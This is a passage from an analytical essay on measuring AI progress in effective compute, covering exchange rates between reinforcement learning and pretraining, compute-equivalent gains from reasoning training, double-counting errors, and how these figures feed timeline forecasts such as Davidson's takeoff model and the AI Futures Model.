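OpenAI's chart for o1 shows how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rise with RL and inference compute. Increasing RL compute about a hundredfold raises the score from roughly 33 to 66 per cent, while increasing inference compute by about the same factor raises it from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute. Ord concludes that scaling RL compute by 10,000 times improves scores about as much as scaling inference compute by 100 times.

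He then relies on two earlier estimates, one from board games and one from Epoch AI, that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more training. Matching three OOMs of inference would take six OOMs of RL, so matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute in total. A hundredfold increase is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4.

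In the form used above, ten times more RL is equivalent to 10^(2/6), or 2.2, times more pretraining, which is within the range from the chess models. If the rate were constant, the best share for RL would be 25 per cent, which is also close to the chess result. The agreement between two such different methods is mildly encouraging, but each of Ord's steps could have led to a different answer.

The charts support the slope comparison. A rise from 33 to 66 over two OOMs is 16.5 points per OOM, so going from 20 to 80 would take about 4,000 times more compute. The o3 launch chart shows a rise from about 26 to 88 over four OOMs, which gives about 7,000. Using log-odds instead of percentages, to allow for scores flattening near 0 and 100, changes the two figures to 11,000 and 4,500. Ord's estimate of 10,000 is a little high but about the right size.

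OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, so the width of each panel at first had to be inferred from the spacing. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's later version of the essay, reproduces a copy of the chart with relative numbers, which confirm the hundredfold range. The lines could still be the middle of an S-curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows several straight stretches turning into S-curves on a wider axis.

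Ord's other checks are weaker. On OpenAI's charts, o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, which fits the rule that ten times more RL is worth half an OOM of inference. The gap between GPT-5 and o3 is similar, and Ord takes this to fit another tenfold increase in RL. But OpenAI had not published GPT-5's RL compute, so that comparison assumes the figure needed to test the rule. Successive models also differ in more than the amount of RL.

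The step from inference to pretraining is the weakest. The trade-off between training and search in a board game may not hold for a language model writing a proof. The conversion also extrapolates beyond the o1 chart, because three OOMs of inference at 30 points each would add 90 points to a score that runs from 0 to 100. The factor of 1,000,000 can therefore only describe progress across a series of increasingly hard tests, and only if the slopes stay the same from one test to the next. Some tasks are also impossible for a model without RL, however long it thinks, so inference cannot be used to convert RL compute into pretraining compute for those tasks.

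Ord connects the poor returns to how little a model learns from rewards, which he estimates is less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as it gets from predicting text. But a constant disadvantage of that kind would not explain them, because it would shift the RL curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

The slope can be shallower only if RL becomes less informative as training goes on. Longer answers could cause this when the model gets only one reward per answer. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so ten times the compute allows only about three times as many steps. That would halve the slope. The exchange rate would then depend on how a developer handles answer length, and a different training method could improve it.

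Ord expected at most one or two more cheap tenfold increases in RL compute. If o1's RL brought total training compute to 1.01 times its pretraining compute and o3's brought it to 1.1 times, the tenfold increase in RL added little to the total. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI suggested for Grok 4, increasing RL by another factor of 1,000,000 would multiply total training compute by about half a million (Ord rounds this up to a million), which nobody could pay for.

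### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that, for problems a model can already solve by thinking longer, more inference often seems a more efficient use of compute than more RL. Its main objection to the 10,000-fold figure is that the figure rests on a few points from one company's early models, and that the slope depends on details outsiders cannot see.

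The slope of RL can change with the training recipe. In the experiments behind the sigmoid law, the ScaleRL recipe improved more than twice as fast as a plain version of GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute. Those runs were far smaller than o1's, so they do not give a corrected number for frontier models, but they show how sensitive Ord's result is to the recipe. If the slope of RL doubled and nothing else changed, 100 times more RL would match 100 times more inference. The 1,000,000 would fall to 1,000, and ten times more RL would be equal to 4.6 times more pretraining instead of 2.2.

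Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the budget, and that better and more varied tasks have probably raised the returns since then. This is plausible, but no published measurement supports it, so Epoch's reply widens the range around Ord's estimate more than it changes the central value.

Ord worries that models trained with more RL need long answers, which a company has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls about five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.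 *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, partly using Epoch AI's own data.

Falling token prices make the expense of long answers more temporary, at least for abilities that some model already has. They do not change the exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute, because a cheaper token lowers the price of an answer whether the ability came from RL or from pretraining. The newest abilities also still arrive at the high end of the price range. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in prices, because small models distilled from larger ones do unusually well on them.

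### The gain from the first round of reasoning training

An exchange rate applies only when there is already some RL to multiply, so it cannot measure the effect of going from no reasoning training to some. That requires an ordinary compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

One way to estimate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from reasoning training is to fit an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for a family of models, mainly OpenAI's GPT series. The curve gives the compute that a model without reasoning training would need to match a reasoning model. Dividing this by the compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built on gives the CEG. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 had a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o. Across three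 benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than their base models.

Some of the pairs are guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Ho and Berg had to assume that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The fitted curve makes the estimated CEG too low, because it counts gains from better algorithms as gains from compute.

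The gain also varies across tasks. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models, and it barely helped with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. It helped a lot with mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

### Paying for the gain at every use

RL lengthens a model's answers, and longer answers are often better. If a CEG is calculated by comparing a reasoning model's score with its base model's score, it therefore counts as a training gain an improvement that comes partly from generating more tokens each time the model is used.

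Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. They attributed the CEG without extended thinking to training and the rest to longer answers, and found a roughly even split. The two parts multiply, so if the total is 10, each is about 3.2. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as they noted, so the half attributed to training still includes some benefit from length.

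Ord used the same data to correct for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of answer length, drew a line through them and extended it back to the length of the base model's answers. The gap between the line and the base model's score at that length is the gain from training with the number of tokens held fixed. The rest of the improvement comes from writing longer answers.

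| Benchmark | Gain at the base model's answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Part of a tenfold CEG left at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 1.5-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 2.4-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 1.2-fold |

The last column is illustrative. It assumes that the total CEG is 10 on every benchmark and that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, so if 9 of the 24 points gained remain, the remaining CEG is 10^(9/24), or 2.4. On those assumptions, fixing the token budget reduces a CEG of 10 to between 1.2 and 2.4.

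That does not mean RL did only a fifth of the work or less. Before RL, the base model could not make good use of an answer 30 times longer, and the data include only one answer length for it. Suppose its score would have stayed the same however much it wrote. Comparing the two models at the longer length would then credit the whole 34-point gain on MATH to RL. The token budget has to be fixed somewhere, and a short budget gives RL the least credit. A complete exchange rate would therefore include the budget *τ*:

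$$R(kP,\,C,\,\tau) = R(P,\,mC,\,\tau)$$

Comparing models at the same number of tokens still isn't quite fair, because the model with more pretraining also takes more compute to run. Compute-optimal pretraining with ten times more compute produces a model with about 3.2 times more parameters, which uses about 3.2 times more compute per token. An answer 30 times longer from the smaller model therefore takes about ten times more compute than an answer of the original length from the larger one. If compute per answer were fixed instead, the smaller model could write about three times as much as the larger one, which would give RL slightly more credit than fixing the number of tokens does.

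OpenAI's chart of RL compute does not show how long the answers were at each stage of training, so part of Ord's RL slope may also come from longer answers. The chess experiment limits this problem by capping responses at 3,072 tokens, although responses could still grow up to that cap.

A fixed token budget can be the wrong control for long tasks. A model that can complete a day's programming will write more than one that can manage only ten minutes' worth, because the job is bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing models at a fixed fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. If a new model does better at the same fraction, the improvement does not come from inference scaling, even if its answers are longer. By that measure, RL could still get credit for most of the improvement when it extends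 a model to larger jobs. But on a fixed set of competition problems, the human cost does not change, so an answer 30 times longer still counts as 30 times more expensive.

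## Adding the parts together

The simplest way to combine a model's physical training compute with its compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) is to multiply them all together:

$$\text{effective compute} = C \times m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

Here *C* is the physical FLOP and each *m* is the CEG of one improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the parts add. A run with 100 times more FLOP and two improvements worth a factor of 3 each has 900 times more effective compute, or almost three orders of magnitude (OOMs).

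The product is meaningful only if every CEG uses the same measure of performance and the same reference recipe, and no improvement changes the value of another. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a developer adds change 1 to the reference recipe and then adds change 2. A run of *C* FLOP with both changes performs like a run of $m_2C$ with only change 1, which performs like a run of $m_1m_2C$ with neither. The product is therefore exact if the developer measures $m_2$ with change 1 in place and $m_1$ at $m_2C$ FLOP instead of at *C*.

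Researchers seldom do this and usually test each change separately in a small run. Testing this way matters a lot when a gain depends on scale. If later improvements multiply effective compute by ten, the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) over an LSTM has to be evaluated at ten times the run's actual compute. The fitted exponent makes the gain 2.6 times larger there than at the actual compute.

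Errors multiply too. If each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about four. If all four are twice too high, the product will be sixteen times too high, which is a real risk because published CEGs are biased upward.

### Aschenbrenner's count from GPT-2 to GPT-4

The best-known count of this kind comes from a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, divided the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 into physical compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling, then projected each of them to the end of 2027:

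| Part | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | Projection, 2023–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute of the base model | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | In addition, from base model to chatbot | In addition, from chatbot to agent |

The compute row uses Epoch AI's estimates of 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. For algorithms, Aschenbrenner started from a trend of half an OOM a year, which gives 2 OOMs over four years. He set the lower end at 1 OOM because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI says it finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, which leaves only about two years of new methods.

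Aschenbrenner also tried to infer the algorithmic gain from prices. At launch, GPT-4 cost about as much per token as GPT-3 had. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model's parameter count grows by half as many OOMs as its effective compute, and the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameter count. If that cost stayed flat, better algorithms must have supplied about half of the growth in effective compute. Since physical compute grew by 1.5 to 2 OOMs between the two models, algorithms would have added another 1.5 to 2. The estimate is naive, as he says, because a company can lower its prices by running a model more efficiently without improving how it was trained.

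His main chart of effective compute shows only base models and, as he notes in the caption, leaves out unhobbling. In the text he proposes counting all three parts in units of effective compute, but later admits that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale. He still thinks its gains are roughly similar in size to those from the other two.

Leaving unhobbling out was the right choice by the conditions above. Two of his examples are reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, which made a small model as popular with human raters as one over 100 times larger, and chain of thought, which he estimates is worth a more than tenfold increase in effective compute in mathematics and reasoning. Adding these would raise the total to between 7.5 and 9 OOMs. But the first figure is based on people's preferences and the second on correct answers, so a model doesn't gain all three extra OOMs on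 any single test. Leaving unhobbling out does mean that the chart omits much of what made GPT-4 useful. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5 per cent and the released version 20 per cent, and better post-training, tools and agent programs later raised the score to nearly 40 per cent.

Critics of the essay have asked what quantity its orders of magnitude measure. They accept that people can count FLOP, but argue that nobody can observe a total that also includes unhobbling. They also doubt that unhobbling grows exponentially, since a tool or a prompt improves a model once. The first complaint is too strong for the first two parts of the total, where a CEG is clearly defined even if the estimates are poor. It is fair for unhobbling, as Aschenbrenner largely concedes.

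### How the projection held up

Aschenbrenner expected frontier training compute to keep growing by half an OOM a year. Compute for the largest runs grew at least that fast. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, 24 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Growth of half an OOM a year would have made it about 15 times.

The best models fell below this trend line. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while the trend implies almost 18 times as much. Companies improved their models mainly through post-training, which the chart does not include.

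The algorithmic projection is harder to check. An audit based on public data up to June 2025 concluded that it was roughly on track. The audit multiplied published efficiency gains from optimisers, mixture-of-experts models and better data to get a total gain of 3.5-fold to 10-fold since GPT-4, which it converted to between 0.4 and 0.8 OOMs a year. But it spread the gains over 15 months, when GPT-4 had been out for 27. Over 27 months, they come to only 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's trend. The audit's factor of 1.5 to 2 for optimisers also looks too high, because Wen, Hall and colleagues measured only 1.1 on their largest models. Secret methods could make up the difference, but we can't confirm that from public data.

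### A 600-fold fall in cost

The nanochat example is a smaller sum with a known answer, a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 over seven years. Here is the split that Steven Byrnes guessed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, on a logarithmic scale:

| Source of the saving | Factor | OOMs | Share of the fall | Fewer FLOP needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 0.78 | 28% | No |
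| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 0.70 | 25% | Yes |
| Engineering optimisations | 2.5 | 0.40 | 14% | No |
| Better data | 8 | 0.90 | 33% | Yes |
| Total | 600 | 2.78 | 100% | |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a rise of about 30 per cent a year in FLOP per dollar, which compounds to about 6 over seven years. Byrnes chose the data factor to make the product match the total, so any error in the other three factors carries over into it. If hardware contributed a factor of 12, for example, data would contribute 4. He adds that newer chips suit Transformers better than their listed speeds indicate. That part of the saving comes from the chip and the network design together, so it doesn't fit naturally under the rule.

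Only part of the 600-fold fall in cost counts towards effective compute. Better algorithms and data count because they reduce the number of FLOP needed, while cheaper chips and better engineering lower the price of each FLOP. Byrnes's guesses therefore give a CEG of 5 × 8 = 40, or about 1.7-fold a year, compared with a 2.5-fold yearly fall in cost.

We can roughly check the factor of 40. Training nanochat took 24 H100-hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, so at a typical 40 per cent of that speed the run used about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-2 is estimated to have taken 1.9 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 55 to 115. This is somewhat more than 40, but close enough to suggest that Byrnes divided the total about correctly between price and quantity. This check can't separate the effect of algorithms on the quantity from the effect of data.

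### Counting a gain twice

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was now about fourfold a year, the figure that Byrnes finds hardest to explain. His team's 2020 paper had put the rate at 1.68-fold a year, which comes from the AlexNet measurement. Amodei describes "compute multipliers" that let a developer reach the same result for less money. He says that every leading company regularly finds small ones (about 1.2), sometimes medium ones (about 2) and occasionally very large ones (about 10).

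A fourfold gain each year compounds to about 16,000-fold over the seven years that Amodei had by then worked on Transformers. Byrnes thinks that is far too much for algorithms. Several readers pointed out that Amodei was guessing at the current rate, not a seven-year average, but Byrnes argues that Amodei's words still imply a total of at least 3,000-fold. Three very large multipliers alone would give 1,000-fold.

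Amodei's fourfold rate is much less puzzling if it is a multiplier on money. He says that running a model more efficiently on its chips and new generations of hardware both shift the cost curve, and that the old 1.68 left both out, which suggests that the fourfold rate includes them. If hardware improves by 30 per cent a year, about 3.1-fold is left for everything else. That is close to the usual estimate from language modelling, though the 3.1-fold figure still includes engineering.

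A forecaster who treats the fourfold rate as purely algorithmic will count some gains twice. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, partly because chips get cheaper. Multiplying 5 by 4 gives 20-fold annual growth in effective compute, while multiplying 5 by 3.1 gives about 15-fold. After four years, the first forecast is too high by a factor of nearly three.

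Chip utilisation can cause the same mistake. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. Byrnes imagines a company that runs its chips at 60 per cent, buys more of them and falls to 40 per cent because the larger cluster spends more time passing data around. Its engineers then get utilisation back to 60 per cent. They might well call this a compute multiplier of 1.5. Suppose that the company had doubled its chips:

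| Stage | Chips | Utilisation | Useful compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| After the purchase | 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| After the engineering work | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |

Useful compute has doubled. Somebody who multiplies the doubling of chips by the engineers' 1.5 will report a threefold increase.

Figures collected by a reader of Byrnes's essay suggest that real companies are in a similar position. Utilisation was 30 per cent for a run on a single chip in 2019, 46 per cent for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39 per cent for Llama 4 in 2025, by which time Meta was using 32,000 chips. Engineers did a great deal of work over those years, mostly to keep utilisation steady as clusters grew. Utilisation also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a company at 40 per cent can gain at most another factor of 2.5 by raising it.

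The way to avoid counting twice is to write out the whole chain from money to performance and put each gain in only one place:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{dollars} \times \frac{\text{peak FLOP}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{CEG}$$

If a forecaster starts from the FLOP that a run performed, that number already includes the first three factors, so the forecaster only needs to apply the CEG. Savings from low-precision number formats could be counted in either the FLOP or the CEG, so the forecaster has to choose one.

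### Gains that are missing from the list

The product is too low when the list of improvements is incomplete. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested only a handful of components, and the same reader lists more than a dozen further methods from DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's recent models that it did not test. (Its lead author replied that most of these fall outside the period under study.)

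Even a complete list of published methods might not be enough. Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 to reach the same scores on a test of common-sense sentence completion. The reader could find no single technique in DeepMind's paper that would explain the difference. Byrnes suspects the training text, since DeepMind had about 20 times more text from books. Whatever the reason, ranking these models by named inventions would have put them in the wrong order, because the later ones would have received credit for two more years of progress.

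### Gains that expire

Multiplying yearly gains over a long period also assumes that each gain still applies at the end. Lower chip prices compound this way, but some software gains help only with the models and tests of their time.

Suppose a company finds a text filter in the first year that makes training small models three times more efficient. In the second year it finds post-training data that give a threefold gain on a popular benchmark, and in the third it improves RL for long programming jobs, also threefold. The yearly gains multiply to 27. But if the company's newest models are so large that they need the text the filter removes, and nobody cares about the old benchmark any more, the gain on the work that now matters is only 3. Multiplying the three gains breaks the condition that every CEG must use the same measure of performance, which is hard to notice when each year's figure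 comes from a different study.

Comparing an old recipe directly with a new one avoids the problem. Aschenbrenner cites a comparison between a GPT-3-style Transformer and one with several years of published changes to its normalisation, position encoding, activation function and optimiser. Together the changes gave a sixfold gain at small scale, which a steady threefold gain every year would have reached in about 20 months. The comparison leaves out mixture-of-experts and better data, so it does not refute the higher rate, but it shows that the lasting changes to a dense Transformer add up to a small gain.

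Many gains do last. The Transformer still beats the LSTM, and the Chinchilla correction still helps anyone who wants the lowest loss for a given training budget. Long forecasts need to separate gains that carry over to the next generation of models from those that do not, because a single yearly rate mixes the two.

### Working backwards from capability

A researcher can instead skip the list of improvements, measure the finished model's capability, and calculate how much compute the reference recipe would need to match that capability. This top-down method counts every improvement once, including unpublished ones.

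The capability scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), which Epoch AI updates and publishes in rescaled form as the Epoch Capabilities Index, can be used for this. With *q* for capability and *k* for the slope within a model family, as before, the effective compute of two models, A and B, has the ratio

$$\frac{\text{effective compute of A}}{\text{effective compute of B}} = e^{(q_A - q_B)/k}$$

GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With the average *k* of 0.168, the ratio of their effective compute is about 500. Matching GPT-5 by scaling up GPT-4's recipe would take about 10^28 FLOP, 20 times as much as the largest known run. Using the slopes of individual Llama families instead gives ratios from 190 to 6,300. Nobody has trained a model with the old recipe at that scale, so we can't know whether its scores would keep rising along the same line.

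The best models gain about 0.55 capability units a year, which by the same formula is 26-fold growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues attribute 0.30 of those units to better software. Their sixfold yearly software gain then leaves about 4.5-fold for physical compute, close to Epoch AI's fivefold trend. Software's share of the yearly progress comes to 54 per cent. That is at the top of the range in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, which gathers estimates from 35 to about 55 per cent. Any such share applies only to the period and the measure used. (The Shapley split from language modelling gave algorithms much less.)

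The top-down total is uncertain because *k* is uncertain, and it depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. It also counts gains from longer answers and practice on benchmark-like questions as gains from the training run.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The two methods can give very different results for the same model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the GPT series.

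Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. In its illustration, a company might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, it could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Applying these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, experiments and training tasks than OpenAI had, as competitors were pressing it to release something.

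Nobody outside OpenAI knows the exact ratio between the two runs. For illustration, suppose that GPT-5 took half as much compute, that pretraining methods improve threefold a year and that reasoning training has a CEG of 10:

| What we count | GPT-5 relative to GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Physical compute | 0.5 |
| Physical compute and half a year of better pretraining | 0.9 |
| The same, with reasoning training | 9 |
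| Top-down, from capability scores of 2.65 and 2.09 | 28 (16 to 106) |

The second row is the kind of number Aschenbrenner's chart uses, and it would show GPT-5 as a small step backwards. The third row doesn't, but it depends almost entirely on the factor of 10, for which Epoch AI's own estimates ran from 1 to 100. The top-down figure is higher still. Part of the gap may come from GPT-5's long answers, since its score comes from its highest reasoning setting. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where RL helps most.

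The last two rows differ by a factor of three but are compatible, since raising the reasoning CEG from 10 to 32 would close the gap. An exchange rate between RL and pretraining would work better here than a fixed CEG, but it would require knowing how much compute OpenAI used for RL, which is secret.

Comparing GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4, which took about five times as much compute, shows a different weakness of the product rule. If we assume both companies have the same algorithms, as a forecast based on industry trends does, Grok 4 has about five times as much effective compute as GPT-5. But their capability scores, 2.51 for Grok 4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, imply that GPT-5 has 2.3 times as much as Grok 4. For both the compute figures and the scores to be right, OpenAI's methods must have been more than 11 times as efficient as xAI's on these tests. Industry averages cannot capture such a difference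 between companies. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had.

The result also depends on which compute we count. Epoch AI compares only the final training runs, but thinks that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5 because of the experiments. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If those experiments made the final run so efficient, some of the apparent software gain comes from the compute used to run them.

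### The models of 2026

Neither method fully accounts for the newest models, because their developers mostly do not publish training compute. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's site still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. Larger runs may exist, because Epoch AI's counts of large models include only those whose compute it can estimate. Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

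The newest estimates, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), cover how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A company's total sets an upper limit on the compute in any one run, but it doesn't show how the company divided its training compute between models, or between pretraining and RL.

Estimates for single models are mostly guesswork. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a frontier model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 2 × 10^28 for one in 2028. It then applies the product rule, multiplying the 15-fold growth in compute by a twofold gain from activating a smaller share of the parameters to get 30-fold growth in effective compute. But the later model would have only about a quarter of the text it needs, so the essay lowers its estimate to perhaps 20-fold. The correction is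 sensible because a shortage of text reduces the value of the other gains, but its size is a matter of judgement.

The top-down method can estimate a model's effective compute even when its physical compute is unknown. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, the highest of any model. A forecaster who knows the slope of the reference recipe can convert that score into effective compute. Dividing the result by physical compute would show how much of it came from better software, but the physical compute figure for Astra is missing. Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, so its estimated effective compute would be lower if the index contained more programming and less mathematics.

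## What forecasts and safety policies do with the number

To use effective compute to forecast when AI will gain an ability, we need to know how much the ability requires and how fast the available amount grows. If algorithms improve faster than a forecaster thought, the available amount grows faster, but the forecast date may not change because some forecasters derive the requirement from the same growth rate.

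### From training compute to automated work

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model sets the compute requirement independently. He asks how many FLOP it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train an AI that could readily do every cognitive task people do for pay. His best guess is 10^36. An AI that could do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would need about 10,000 times less. He calls this difference of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) the "effective FLOP gap". In the model, as the largest training run crosses the gap, AI takes over more tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the rest of the crossing.

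The model has no separate term for reinforcement learning (RL) or unhobbling. RL compute would count as training compute, and a better RL recipe as better software. Unhobbling is covered by the word "readily", which means companies could use AI profitably for the task after about a year of engineering and reorganisation. The requirement therefore already allows for the tools and agent programs they would build in that year. A forecaster who also multiplied effective compute by an unhobbling factor would count them twice.

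Any error in the growth rate changes the predicted date for meeting a requirement of this kind. If we ignore the feedback from automated research, four OOMs take 7.2 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth in the early forecasts and 3.9 years at the 10.7-fold growth in later data.

### The AI Futures model

A more recent model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder, and when AI will reach superintelligence. It measures effective compute using the present-day training process as the reference recipe, instead of the algorithms of 2020.

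This definition compares the performance of finished models, so it includes the gains from RL without converting them separately. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so the forecasting model uses METR's time horizon to estimate it. The time horizon is the length of task that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. These agents work with tools and scaffolding, so the estimate also includes some gains from unhobbling.

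In the model, the share of tasks that AI can automate follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The model splits compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running automated coders, and the coders' work speeds up further progress.

In the model's units, GPT-5 has about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. The capability scores of Ho and colleagues gave a ratio of about 500. Both ratios could be right in their own units, because the model relies on long coding tasks, the scores rely on a mixture of benchmarks, and the two use different reference recipes. But a forecaster who took a requirement from one and a growth rate from the other could be off by more than a factor of 10.

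The forecast is very sensitive to how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes. By default, each doubling takes less than the one before. When one user of the interactive version made every doubling take the same amount, the forecast date for the Automated Coder was as late as 2042. If the first doubling takes 0.66 OOMs, ten equal doublings take 6.6 OOMs, but ten doublings that each take 10 per cent less than the last take only 4.3.

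### A forecast that is four orders of magnitude short

Suppose an ability requires four more OOMs of effective compute, and training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 1.18 OOMs, and the wait is 3.4 years. If they improve tenfold, it grows 50-fold, or 1.70 OOMs, and the wait is 2.4 years. The two waits differ by about a year, and they would differ more if compute grew more slowly, because algorithms would then account for more of the growth.

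A one-time accounting error has a smaller effect. For example, counting a tenfold gain from reasoning training twice makes the remaining distance look one OOM shorter, which moves the forecast date forward by about 10 months at the lower growth rate and 7 months at the higher one.

These calculations keep the requirement at four OOMs. But suppose the forecaster got the four OOMs by looking at past progress and judging that the ability is 3.4 years' worth of it away. If algorithms were really improving tenfold a year all along, those 3.4 years contain 5.8 OOMs instead of four. The requirement rises along with the growth rate, and the date stays put:

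| How the forecaster set the requirement | Growth of training compute | Wait if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Wait if they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 4 OOMs | 5-fold | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Independently, at 4 OOMs | 2-fold | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |
| As 3.4 years of past progress | 5-fold | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| As 3.4 years of past progress | 2-fold | 5.1 years | 4.4 years |

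Davidson's requirement belongs in the first two rows. The AI Futures model is closer to the last two, because it calibrates effective compute to the past trend in time horizons. As long as past trends continue, an error in the algorithmic rate largely cancels out. The error matters when compute growth slows, because the forecaster must then know how much past progress came from compute.

### If compute growth slows

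The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues argue that they would slow down too, because researchers need compute for experiments. Their model has two parts. The time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by an algorithmic factor *A*. Algorithms improve according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

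where *E* is the compute used for experiments. A higher λ means that more experiments speed up research more, and a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find faster. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that its growth rate is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This stays constant only if *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*, on a logarithmic scale. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate *g*, the horizon therefore grows at

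$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1 per cent of extra effective compute. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Applied to the last two rows of the table, this means that slowing compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year stretches 3.4 years to 7.9, whatever the algorithmic rate was.

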